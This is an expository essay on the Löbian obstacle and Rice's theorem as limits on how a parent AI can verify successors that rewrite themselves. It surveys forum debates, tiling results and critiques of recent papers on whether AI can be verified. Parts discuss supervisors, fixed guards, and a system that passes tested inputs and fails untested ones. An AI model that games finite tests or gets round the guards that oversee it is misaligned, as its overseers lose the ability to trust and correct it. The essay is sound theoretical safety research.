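Yanofsky describes an example by the logician Rohit Parikh that shows how much a step from □φ to φ could shorten proofs. Let Cₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Cₙ has no proof shorter than n characters". If T is consistent, Cₙ is true and all of its proofs have at least n characters. But T has a short proof that Cₙ is provable. If Cₙ had no proof at all, it would have no short one, so it would be true, and T could prove it by checking every text shorter than n characters. "Cₙ is not provable" therefore implies "Cₙ is provable", so Cₙ is provable. When n is 10¹⁰⁰, this argument is still short, but nobody could ever write out a proof of Cₙ itself. Weaver's machine could prove that a proof exists but could not write it out, so it would be stuck here, even though it could in principle settle the question by a finite search.

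Undecidability also has a bounded version. According to Pérez-Acle's result, a checker that is always right about what programs do within N steps must itself run for about N steps on some program. This is a bound on the time needed to predict the worst-case program, whereas the bounded Löb argument gives the length of the proof that a parent needs before it can trust other proofs.

### When a proof makes its conclusion true

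Critch proved his theorem to study the prisoner's dilemma, not limits on successors. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code. Critch's FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

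When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program seems to wait for the other. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this wrong at first.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". T can prove from FairBot's code that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T then proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

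Here the step that the parent was missing is available, and Löb's theorem helps. FairBot makes the trust sentence true by acting on the proof, so T doesn't need to be sound for this. A proof that writing 3 and 4 is safe doesn't make it safe, because the payoff is −1000 whether or not there is a proof. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle only when an agent needs proofs to be right about something that the proofs don't bring about.

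Two FairBots can cooperate without having the same text. Critch proves that cooperation also occurs between different programs that follow a similar rule, whereas a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if someone adds a comment to the other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked results of this kind in Lean and found that some outcomes depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

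### A parent with a halting oracle

Another way to remove undecidability is to imagine a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. No computer can do this, but logicians use the idea to compare how hard different problems are.

A parent with this oracle can ask about the program that looks for a contradiction in T and stops if it finds one. The answer is that it runs forever, so T is consistent. Let T⁺ be the theory T with all the oracle's correct answers of the form "program q runs forever" as extra axioms. (The answers "program q halts" add nothing, because T can prove them from the record of the run.)

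In T⁺, the parent can trust all of T's proofs about prohibitions, because the consistency of T is enough to justify that trust. The parent can therefore approve the register successor.

It cannot extend the same trust to proofs that a program eventually halts. For any single program, it can ask the oracle. But a parent that wants to approve a successor in advance needs the general statement "if T proves that a program halts, then it halts", and this amounts to the consistency of T⁺:

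- If T proves that q halts when in fact it runs forever, T⁺ is inconsistent, because it has "q runs forever" as an axiom.
- If T⁺ is inconsistent, the contradiction uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers. T then proves that at least one of these programs halts. A program that runs them all side by side and stops when one of them stops will in fact run forever, but T proves that it halts.

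The second incompleteness theorem implies that T⁺, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the general statement either. A proof can use only finitely many of the oracle's answers, and no finite set of answers covers everything T might prove.

If the successor has the same oracle and acts on proofs in T⁺, the parent needs trust sentences for T⁺. Löb's theorem holds for T⁺ too, because when T⁺ proves a sentence, it can also prove that the proof exists and that the oracle's answers in it are true. Giorgi Japaridze described this pattern in the 1980s with a provability logic that has many boxes. One box can stand for provability in T, the next for provability in T⁺, and later ones for theories with more powerful oracles. Löb's theorem holds for each box. Also, if T does not prove φ, then T⁺ proves that T does not prove φ. So each theory can prove which sentences the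 theories below it fail to prove, but it cannot prove all the trust sentences for its own proofs.

Undecidability returns at the same point, because the oracle answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that can consult it. Such a program could ask the oracle about itself and do the opposite of what it answers. Of the cases here, this one best supports the idea that the two limits are one problem, because a stronger device moves both up by one level.

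### Belief without programs

Löb's theorem also appears where no program is involved. In logics of knowledge and belief, the box stands for "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions under which Löb's theorem holds for such a box:

- The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a single step of inference.
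- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It can form sentences that refer to its own beliefs about those same sentences.

One widely used logic of belief, KD45, meets the first three conditions and also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Suppose we also allow self-referring sentences. Since the agent never believes 0 = 1, it is a theorem that if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in the common logics of knowledge, which have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. In those logics, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything.

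A defender of these logics can reply that they contain no self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can form such sentences, and that logicians already use one when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this". The second point is weak, because adding common knowledge to the standard logic of knowledge keeps it consistent, so not every kind of self-reference is harmful. The first point is better, but it applies only to agents whose language is rich enough to express self-referring sentences.

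Ahrenbach proposes dropping the third condition, so that an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but his logic still has the axiom that known sentences are true, and a simpler argument that doesn't use the third condition leads to a contradiction. Let λ be equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know λ, which means that λ is true. This proves λ, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which is a contradiction. Logicians call this the paradox of the knower. An agent that can form such sentences has to give up more than Ahrenbach proposes, either the general principle that its knowledge is true or the assumption that it knows every theorem.

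### Three small systems

Löb's theorem can hold in a decidable system. One example is the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, which has the theorem as an axiom. Its formulas contain letters that stand for arbitrary sentences, so GL deals with patterns such as □p → p rather than with particular sentences. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL derives exactly the patterns that Peano arithmetic proves whatever sentences replace the letters.

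GL is decidable because any pattern that it does not derive fails in some finite diagram of points and arrows, and we can calculate in advance how large a diagram we need to consider. In these diagrams, □p is true at a point if p is true at every point that an arrow leads to. Take a single point with no arrows and let p be false there. Then □p is true, because there is no point at which p could fail, but p is false. So □p → p is not a theorem. A procedure can answer every such question about patterns, and that does not make the trust sentence any more provable. (It doesn't decide whether a particular program halts, because a letter reveals nothing about the sentence it stands for.)

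The logician Dan Willard constructed theories of arithmetic that prove a form of their own consistency. They avoid the second incompleteness theorem because they are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product, and the usual proof of the theorem relies on that fact. The halting problem is still undecidable, because its undecidability does not depend on the theory we use to study programs. A parent that used one of Willard's theories would struggle with much ordinary reasoning about programs, because it could not prove that multiplication always has a result. The consistency it could prove would also cover only certain kinds of proof.

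Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, avoids both limits. A procedure can decide every sentence in it, though some take an enormous amount of computation. The theory can express that two registers add up to 8, and it can list the pairs whose product is 12, but it has no formula for "x times y is z" in general. It therefore cannot describe arbitrary programs or its own proofs, so neither the contrary program nor the sentence L can be expressed in it. A parent that reasoned only in this theory would avoid both limits because it could not state the question of whether to trust a successor.

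### The limits side by side

The two limits are therefore different problems whose proofs use the same method. A time limit removes undecidability and reduces the Löbian obstacle to a matter of extra computation. Using a stronger theory removes the obstacle for a successor that uses a weaker one, but does not affect undecidability. The table also includes Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which explains why a proof-checking gate rejects some harmless programs even when approving them would not require trusting another prover.

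| | Rice's theorem | First incompleteness theorem | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it quantify over? | For every gate, some program | For every consistent theory like T, some sentence | Every sentence φ that T does not prove |
| What is missing? | A gate that is right about all programs | A proof or refutation of that sentence | A proof in T that if φ is provable, then φ |
| Does one known program trigger it? | No, because some gate is right about any given program | Yes, once we fix T: the program that looks for a proof that it runs forever | Yes, once we fix T: an exact copy of the parent |
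| What lifts it? | A time limit, or a restriction to programs of a recognisable form | A stronger theory, for any one program | A parent whose theory is stronger than the successor's |
| At what price? | No verdict on what happens after the limit, or on programs of other forms | The stronger theory leaves other sentences open | The theory gets weaker with every generation |

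## Does the obstacle matter if engineers already verify the programs they choose to write?

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who worked on machine learning and verification, argued against MIRI's interest in the Löbian obstacle in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum where MIRI's researchers often discussed their work. He gave two counterexamples to the claim that Löb's theorem makes it hard for a logical system to reason about its own future. First, people predict their own behaviour fairly well, and he saw no reason why an AI should be different. Second, verification tools prove facts about programs every day even though no method works for all programs, because, he argued, the undecidable cases rarely come up in practice.

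Benja Fallenstein, whose paper with Soares contains the suggester-verifier design, defended MIRI's side and thought that the second counterexample missed the point.

### How engineers live with Rice's theorem

The tools Steinhardt had in mind return a proof that a program meets a specification, a counterexample showing that it does not, or "unsure." Like the Rust compiler, they usually test a simpler condition that guarantees the specification, so they cannot approve some correct programs. An AI that gets "unsure" for a proposed change to its code can propose a different one.

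One commenter had written such a tool for Microsoft's .NET platform, where programs keep temporary values on a stack and each instruction expects values of a certain type. The tool records which types could be on the stack after each instruction. If one branch of a program leaves a number on the stack, the other leaves text, and the next instruction needs a number, a tool like this rejects the program, even if the second branch never runs.

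Another commenter, who worked on the theory of programming languages, disputed that undecidable cases rarely come up. Rice's theorem is a constant nuisance in that field, and researchers deal with it by designing languages and algorithms in which undecidable questions cannot arise. This corrects Steinhardt's explanation but supports his conclusion, because engineers succeed by choosing which programs to write, and a parent can choose its successor in the same way.

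### Replacing the function that chooses actions

Steinhardt described a program that repeats one loop forever. In each round it chooses an action, works out how the action changes the world, and calculates the utility of the new state. The AI considers replacing the function that chooses actions with a new one. It wants to know that from some round onwards, the new function will always do better than the old one would have done:

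> There is a number N such that, for every n > N, utility₂(n) > utility(n).

He expected this to be undecidable for arbitrary functions. Fallenstein supplied the proof, which uses another version of the contrary program.

But the AI chooses the new function. Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces. We draw an arrow from one piece to another whenever at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The pieces and arrows are the states and transitions of a finite automaton, and a computer can follow the arrows to find which pieces it may reach.

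He did not work out an example, but a thermostat can serve as one. The utility of a round is 1 if the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, and 0 otherwise. When the heater is on, the room warms by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees per round. When it is off, the room cools by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees per round until it reaches the outdoor temperature of 5 degrees. The old function never turns the heater on, and the new one turns it on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. With the new function, the automaton has three pieces.

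| Piece | Temperature | Where the next round can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 18 | Cold or mild |
| Mild | 18 to 22 | Mild |
| Hot | Above 22 | Hot or mild |

The only arrow from "mild" leads back to "mild", so a room that starts at 20 degrees stays mild forever, and the new function earns 1 in every round. With the old function, the room loses at least half a degree per round, so from the fifth round onwards it is below 18 degrees and the old function earns nothing. The condition holds with N = 4. This short argument covers infinitely many temperatures and rounds.

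The method can also fail to prove something true about the real room. If the room starts at 15 degrees, it would be mild after six rounds at most, but the AI would have to answer "unsure" because the arrow from "cold" back to "cold" allows the automaton to stay there forever. The AI can fix this by splitting the range from 5 to 18 degrees into 26 bands of half a degree, because each round of heating moves the room into a higher band.

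One objection was that an AI limited to such functions would be badly hampered. Steinhardt replied that these methods had been extremely successful with fairly complex systems. He also suggested a more general method of accepting any change that comes with a proof that it is safe. This would exclude changes that are safe but not provably safe, which did not seem very restrictive to him.

### Successors that act on proofs

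According to Fallenstein, MIRI's work starts from that general method. MIRI objected to the proof-checking gate because it rejects the kind of successor at issue, one that will reason for itself, and not because it misses some safe programs. The work on the Löbian obstacle was never an attempt to get around undecidability, though Fallenstein admitted to having briefly hoped for this at a workshop in April 2013, until another participant, Paul Christiano, showed that the hope was unfounded.

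We can see this by applying the automaton to the register successor. The pieces are the untouched registers, the winning pairs and the losing pairs. The suggester may propose any pair, so the automaton needs an arrow from "untouched" to "losing" unless the parent can show that the verifier never accepts a proof that a losing pair is safe. Showing this requires the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. Smaller pieces removed the unwanted arrow for the thermostat, but they don't help here, because the parent is missing a proof about T, not information about the contents of the registers.

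Steinhardt correctly pointed out that a program analyser can analyse its own code like any other program. That analysis might establish, for example, that the analyser never misuses memory, but the parent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true, which is a different property. Steinhardt also suggested, while noting that his logic was rusty, that overcoming Gödel's incompleteness theorem would also overcome Löb's theorem. Another participant replied that program analysers don't overcome incompleteness but cope with it by answering "unsure", which does nothing about the limit from Löb's theorem.

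Steinhardt accepted that a parent cannot simply argue that its successor is safe because the successor will do only what it proves safe. He called this strategy naive and saw no reason to develop a branch of logic to make it work when the parent could put more work into the proof instead. For the registers, the parent might add a guard that computes the payoff of every pair.

Fallenstein answered that Steinhardt was relying on the naive strategy himself. Steinhardt believed his own AI would be safe because it would accept only changes with a proof of safety, which means inferring "the change is safe" from "there is a proof that the change is safe". Fallenstein considered this good reasoning and wanted the AI to be able to use it too. The reply works against anyone who trusts every change that comes with a valid proof. It does not apply to the thermostat, because its designer never has to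 trust a proof that somebody else will find later.

### A million generations

The question is therefore whether a parent can always manage with successors like the thermostat. Fallenstein argued that it cannot, because a successor may build successors of its own. Suppose AI₁ builds AI₂, which builds AI₃, and so on up to AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. The people who build AI₁ cannot examine the last design, which will come from a much smarter machine and follow principles they don't understand. They can only argue in general terms that the last AI is safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, which is true because that one's predecessor builds only safe AIs, and so on back to AI₁. AI₁ is not much smarter than its designers, so it has to justify building AI₂ in the same general terms, by concluding that AI₂ will reason correctly about the program AI₂ creates.

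Each generation has to check more than the next one's code. Building a successor is an action, so a proof that AI₂ is harmless has to cover everything AI₂ might build. Suppose the new thermostat function may replace itself with a third function whenever it finds a proof in T that the room will stay mild. The automaton then needs an arrow from "mild" to "cold", unless the parent can show that such proofs are always right. To rule out that arrow, the parent needs the trust sentence, even if the function can replace itself only once.

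The parent can approve a million generations without trusting any proof that they will find, provided that every write to the registers has to pass a fixed guard and no program in the chain can alter the guard. It can prove both facts from the design of the first machine, and by induction they hold in every later generation. But the guard never becomes more capable than AI₁ made it. That is no problem if the guard only has to add and multiply two numbers, but it is a serious one if later generations are supposed to recognise dangers that AI₁ could not.

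A commenter proposed a test case for such a fixed safeguard. A robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button, and pressing the button kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes every plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot may also rewrite its own code if the module approves the change. The question is whether the module would veto replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one.

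If the module only has to compare the two programs, it can prove that both methods put every list in the same order and approve the change, leaving aside the effects of the extra speed. If it has to prove from scratch that the new program will never press the button, it must show that the new program's module, which is identical to itself, makes reliable predictions. A module that predicts by searching for proofs then runs into the Löbian obstacle. Even if the module only compares programs, switching to a better way of predicting raises the same problem, because the new module will approve plans that the old one would have vetoed.

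The argument from the chain therefore shows that abstract trust is unavoidable if later generations are to redesign the part of the program that decides what is safe. It doesn't show that designers must allow this, and Steinhardt's methods are enough for those who keep that part fixed and simple.

### How much confidence does a rewrite need?

Fallenstein suspected the real disagreement was about confidence, and asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain. The emulation makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, trying to become superintelligent without losing its values, and checks each change by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected it would end up with very different values, stop functioning, or realise that it could not be sure enough and give up most of the changes. By the same arithmetic as in Yudkowsky's case for proofs, a 99 per cent chance of getting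 through a billion changes allows a risk of only about one in a hundred billion per change. The only method Fallenstein knew that might reach this level was formal proof.

Steinhardt did not think the emulation described their disagreement well. In a separate reply, he observed that people still make good predictions after making bad ones. Another participant answered that an ordinary mistake affects one situation, whereas a mistake in rewriting one's own decision procedure affects every later situation. This is a good answer, but the estimate of one in a hundred billion also assumes that nothing ever corrects a mistake. An agent that can return to its old version could accept a higher risk, as long as the mistake doesn't damage its ability to notice that something is wrong.

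Fallenstein then guessed that Steinhardt took human reasoning as a sign that some similar way of reasoning exists that isn't subject to Löb's theorem and can be made safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, since it affects only people who write formal proofs in a fixed system and have a computer check them. But Fallenstein thought it unlikely that a safe form of human-like reasoning exists, and doubted that AI research would find a safe method by accident. MIRI was looking for something close to logic because it at least had a way to search there.

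Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein had much evidence on this point. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had produced no concrete example of the obstacle, and that every case he knew from his own work pointed the other way. Fallenstein could offer toy models but not a real AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could write down a real AI of that kind. Today's verification tools are not good evidence against the obstacle, since people don't use them to approve programs that go on to design further programs. The developer of the .NET tool pointed out that its human programmer also supplied the idea of tracking types, and the tool only filled in the details. An AI that could use only proof strategies supplied by people would have large gaps in its abilities.

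Christiano, whose work on probabilities in logic had helped start the argument, made a more modest case for studying the obstacle. He agreed that MIRI had overstated the importance of his result, and said that nobody expects a catastrophe to result from building an AI that cannot handle Löb's theorem. But there is still no formal account of an agent that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and any such account has to deal with the obstacle. This argument holds even if Steinhardt is right that no practical AI will ever decide by proof. However, it treats the obstacle as a test for theories of reasoning, which is a much weaker reason for concern than a danger to real systems.

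### Trusting equivalent programs

In another forum discussion, a commenter objected to using logic because words like "belief" and "trust" are hard to express in provability logic, and arguments that mix formal and informal steps easily go wrong. The commenter preferred to describe agents as programs. On this view, the main limit is Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

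A method can still recognise many pairs of equivalent programs. The simplest one compares their texts character by character, and better ones might ignore comments or recognise two sorting algorithms as equivalent. A program can then trust any program it recognises as equivalent to itself. The commenter conceded that this assumes flawless compilers and hardware, but thought the assumption unavoidable because no program can certify the machine it runs on.

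This works for a successor that is meant to do the same as its parent, only faster. The register successor writes 2 and 6 where the parent would leave the registers alone, so even a perfect test of equivalence would reject it. Describing the agents as programs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent and successor are already programs, and the parent has to show what the successor's search for proofs can lead to. Rice's theorem is the main limit only for a parent that needs only successors equivalent to itself.

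### Redefining trust

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later essay on the same forum, objects to the definition of trust that leads to the problem. A theory's symbols get their meaning from a mapping to things in the world, and whether provable sentences are true depends on this mapping. For example, a chess program that has never been told about castling can reason without a logical error and still be wrong about the game. So every agent that acts on its reasoning has to believe, without proof, that its reasoning fits the world. The essay argues that the agent can extend this belief to proofs from any source, including those of another agent, and that the obstacle then disappears.

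A critic in the comments asked what such an agent would do differently. If the belief has no influence on its decisions, the agent is unchanged. If it does, the agent in effect uses a stronger theory. It can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that shares its belief, so it cannot trust a copy of itself. The essayist accepted Löb's theorem and all of the original mathematics, and proposed that parent and successor should both act only on proofs in T, whatever else they believe. The critic replied that either the successor is then weaker than its parent, or the parent is under the same restriction and cannot decide to build it.

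They also disagreed about the word "trust". The writer considered a definition faulty if it implies that an agent cannot trust itself. For the critic, to trust an agent is to rely on it for critical tasks, and an agent that can't rely on its own copy has a faulty design. Much later, the critic conceded that it had been wrong to insist so stubbornly on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present an obstacle.

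The concession about the definition does not answer the critic's first objection, because the proposal gives the same result as a parent with a stronger theory.

The essay is more convincing as advice to designers, who can let a machine act on T's proofs without requiring T to prove its own soundness. But it contains no rule for deciding which successors the machine may give the same permission.

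### Expected utility instead of proofs

Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks that proving a safety condition for every action is a poor aim, and that it would be better to prove some safety properties of the whole system, show that they persist when the system changes itself, and examine what happens if the assumptions are not quite true. He also thinks that maximising expected utility is a better model of an agent than searching for proofs. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so it repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

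The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues contains theorems of this kind. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its behaviour for all situations at once. Suppose it could either rewire itself today so that it will write 2 and 6 tomorrow, or pretend to rewire itself and write 2 and 6 tomorrow anyway. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, both plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues find this version unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its choices in one calculation has no later decisions that it needs to trust.

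In a second version, the agent decides one situation at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, which may give it a reason to change itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and cannot remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80 per cent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. It would therefore press red twice and get $5, when it could get $10 by rewiring itself to press green. The theorems for this version assume that the agent expects no such failures of coordination.

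The theorem the paper presents as its most realistic result needs two more assumptions that matter here. Each change can affect only one of the agent's choices and cannot force further changes, which excludes a long chain of redesigned successors. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it already knew which action that would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Their result avoids Löb's theorem, but it assumes much of the trust that the parent could not prove.

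Demski still seems right to criticize the older aim, since a requirement that blocks an exact copy is too strict. The guard on the registers already fits his alternative, because "every write passes the guard" is a property of the whole system, and that property tiles if no program in the chain can alter the guard. One reader suggested a similar approach for AI in general, keeping the top level of the learning method fixed and letting everything below it become powerful. Demski was more pessimistic, because if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

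## Which limit do recent arguments that AI cannot be verified rest on?

A parent can verify a successor that it has designed to be verifiable, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the successor acts on its own proofs. Some recent papers reach broader conclusions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can fully verify an AI with general abilities, and that only a system that has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) argues that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as a human. Zhang and colleagues list Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle as two separate barriers to self-improvement and propose a way around each.

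Whether these conclusions affect a parent depends on which theorem the argument uses, what it quantifies over, and whether its conclusion applies to a successor designed to be checkable, such as the thermostat.

| Conclusion | Theorem | What the argument covers | Does it reach a checkable successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can verify a fixed AI | Rice's, Gödel's first and Trakhtenbrot's | All programs, all sentences or all finite sizes | No |
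| No algorithm can tell whether a rewrite keeps an AI safe | Rice's | All programs, under one rewriting rule | No |
| Every supervisor needs a supervisor | Rice's | Supervisors that rewrite themselves | No, if the supervisor stays fixed |
| Passing tests does not establish safety | Neither Rice's nor Löb's | For every series of tests, some series of programs | Yes, if the parent only runs tests |
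| No algorithm can tell whether a successor is an improvement | Rice's | All successors | No |
| A system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level | A contrary program, with an assumption close to Löb's theorem | For every system, some program that refers to it | Only if the successor relies on the system's verdicts |

### The distinction in 2015

Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys the obstacles to software that gets better at improving itself. He treats Rice's theorem as a problem for searching through all possible program texts, because such a search has to test whatever programs it finds, but he says that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid this problem. He lists Löb's theorem separately, as an obstacle to verifying that modified versions of the software keep the original goal.

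His wording of Rice's theorem doesn't make this distinction. He writes that for any arbitrarily chosen program, it is impossible to test whether it has a non-trivial property. Read literally, this would apply even to the program "write 2, write 6, stop", which is easy to test.

For designed programs, Yampolskiy sees other difficulties. A change that improves a program's chess may make its poker worse, so it may be unclear what counts as an improvement. A safety proof also covers only one version of the code, so someone has to redo it after every change, although he suspects that adapting a proof to slightly modified code is easier than starting again. The thermostat example supports this. If its heater comes on below 19.5 degrees instead of 20, we only have to re-examine the "mild" row of the table, and the room still stays mild. If the heater comes on below 19 degrees, the room may cool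 to 17.5, and the proof fails.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. The argument uses neither theorem. It shows only that a program's abilities, in this broad sense, include everything it can do by rewriting itself. A program may still make itself faster by rewriting itself, and solve in an hour a problem that would otherwise have taken it a century.

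### Verifying an AI that does not change

Gumbau Mezquita begins with a fixed AI, and his Theorem 1 states that no universal procedure can certify its safe behaviour infallibly, completely and efficiently. He first considers verifiers for infinitely many inputs and argues against them with Rice's theorem, adding Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for those that search for proofs.

He concludes from Rice's theorem that safety is undecidable for a Turing-complete AI, one that can carry out any computation. But the theorem is about the set of all programs, not the computing power of any one of them. For example, a successor could accept any program text, run it in isolated memory, and copy the resulting pair into the registers only if the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. This successor can carry out any computation, and the program inside it can rewrite itself any number of times.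 A short proof still shows that the successor never writes a losing pair.

This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's Expressivity Invariant, the principle that a system expressive enough for general intelligence cannot be certified. He could reply that the guard makes the AI less general, since he says that an AI under such a monitor loses control over decisions the monitor's language cannot express. That is a real drawback, but the guard limits what the AI may do without a check and does not reduce its computing power.

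For finite machines, he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the memory cells and time steps of a computer. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. For any program, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of it, and this sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if the program halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly if the program runs forever. If a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could use it to list all the programs that run forever, which no program can do.

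Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to machines that are certain to halt. Exhaustive search can settle whether one finite machine meets a specification, but no method can decide, for every specification, whether machines of every size meet it. This is a good argument against expecting finiteness to solve the general problem, but a parent with one successor may still find a proof that covers every size, like the induction for the program that adds 1 to a counter.

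Exhaustive search may also take too long. Gumbau Mezquita argues that for some specifications, checking even one fixed finite machine is intractable, assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity. He notes that this does not make every specification hard to check.

### Will the next version still be safe?

The second part of his paper is about an AI that changes. He fixes a procedure that turns any program into its next version, and assumes that if two programs behave alike, so do their next versions. He also assumes that an idle loop counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe. His Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will keep the present one's status as safe or unsafe.

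Whether a program keeps its status under this rule depends only on what the program does, so keeping it is a semantic property. The idle loop has this property and the damaged program lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies. The proof is correct, and Gumbau Mezquita says he is applying Rice's theorem one level up. The proof fixes one rule and covers every program to which that rule could apply.

He then draws two conclusions in Corollary 4. The first is that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the update rule produces a next version that does the same as the old one on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is right about all of them. The only undecidable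 question here is whether a program is safe now.

The first conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it halts on input 0. Suppose also that the next version responds to input 0 by running the old version first on 0 and then on 1. If the old version is safe, the next one is safe exactly when the old one also halts on 1. No algorithm can decide, for every program that halts on 0, whether it also halts on 1.

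An algorithm can be right about the single sequence of programs that makes up a system's history without being right about all programs. So the second conclusion, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, does not follow. For example, suppose "safe" again means halting on every input, and each version is built from the last by a fixed rule. Given an input, the new version runs the old version on 0 and on that input. If the two answers are equal, it returns that answer plus 1. Otherwise it runs forever.

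| Old version | Next version | Is the next version safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 0 to every input | Answers 1 to every input | Yes |
| Answers 1 to every input | Answers 2 to every input | Yes |
| Repeats its input | Answers 1 to input 0 and runs forever on all others | No |
| Never answers | Never answers | No |

Because of the last two rows, the rule meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. But a system that starts in the first row does something new after every rewrite, and induction proves that it stays safe forever. So the corollary is false as a general statement.

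In his summary, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate, but he uses "narrow AI" in two different senses. Early in the paper it means a system whose logic is too weak for the arithmetic of whole numbers, and in the corollary it means a system that has stopped changing. An interpreter for a programming language, for example, may never change and yet be able to run any program.

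Gumbau Mezquita's practical advice is closer to what the theorem supports. He accepts that Theorem 7 may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of rewrites, and he treats the lost freedom as the tradeoff. A parent makes this tradeoff when it accepts only successors with the same guarded write command. Certificates for single versions do combine into a certificate for the whole sequence if each version provably passes the guard on unchanged, contrary to his objection that they never combine.

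Gumbau Mezquita doubts that requiring a proof for every rewrite would help, because nothing guarantees in general that the repeated check is correct. For a proof-checking gate, the soundness of T guarantees this. A successor that has to prove the soundness of T for itself faces the Löbian obstacle, but Gumbau Mezquita never uses Löb's theorem.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI, so Theorem 7 applies to the supervisor too, and to any AI that supervises it. His Theorem 8 states that no tower of such supervisors, however high, gives an unconditional certificate for the AI at the bottom.

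The theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that can damage it, but a system can carry out any computation without doing this. A supervisor that requires proofs also does not have to match the system it supervises. Keel, the verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, can check a proof however capable the program that found it, and it does not rewrite itself between checks.

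The proof also treats the lasting correctness of one particular supervisor as undecidable, but Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a single program.

Löb's theorem gives better support for a regress of this kind. If every supervisor acts on proofs and has to prove that the one below it proves only truths, then each needs a stronger theory than the one below. None of them can prove that the theory at the top is sound, so people have to accept it on other grounds. A short chain of supervisors is still useful to anyone who accepts that theory.

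### Failures beyond the tests

Many checks look only at a sample of behaviour. Suppose that in round t a gate tests inputs 0 to t and approves any program that passes. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that changes each round so that it answers correctly on inputs up to t and wrongly on all later ones. The gate approves this system in every round, even though it fails on every untested input. His Theorem 9 extends this to any gate that tests finitely many inputs per round and approves any program that gets them all right.

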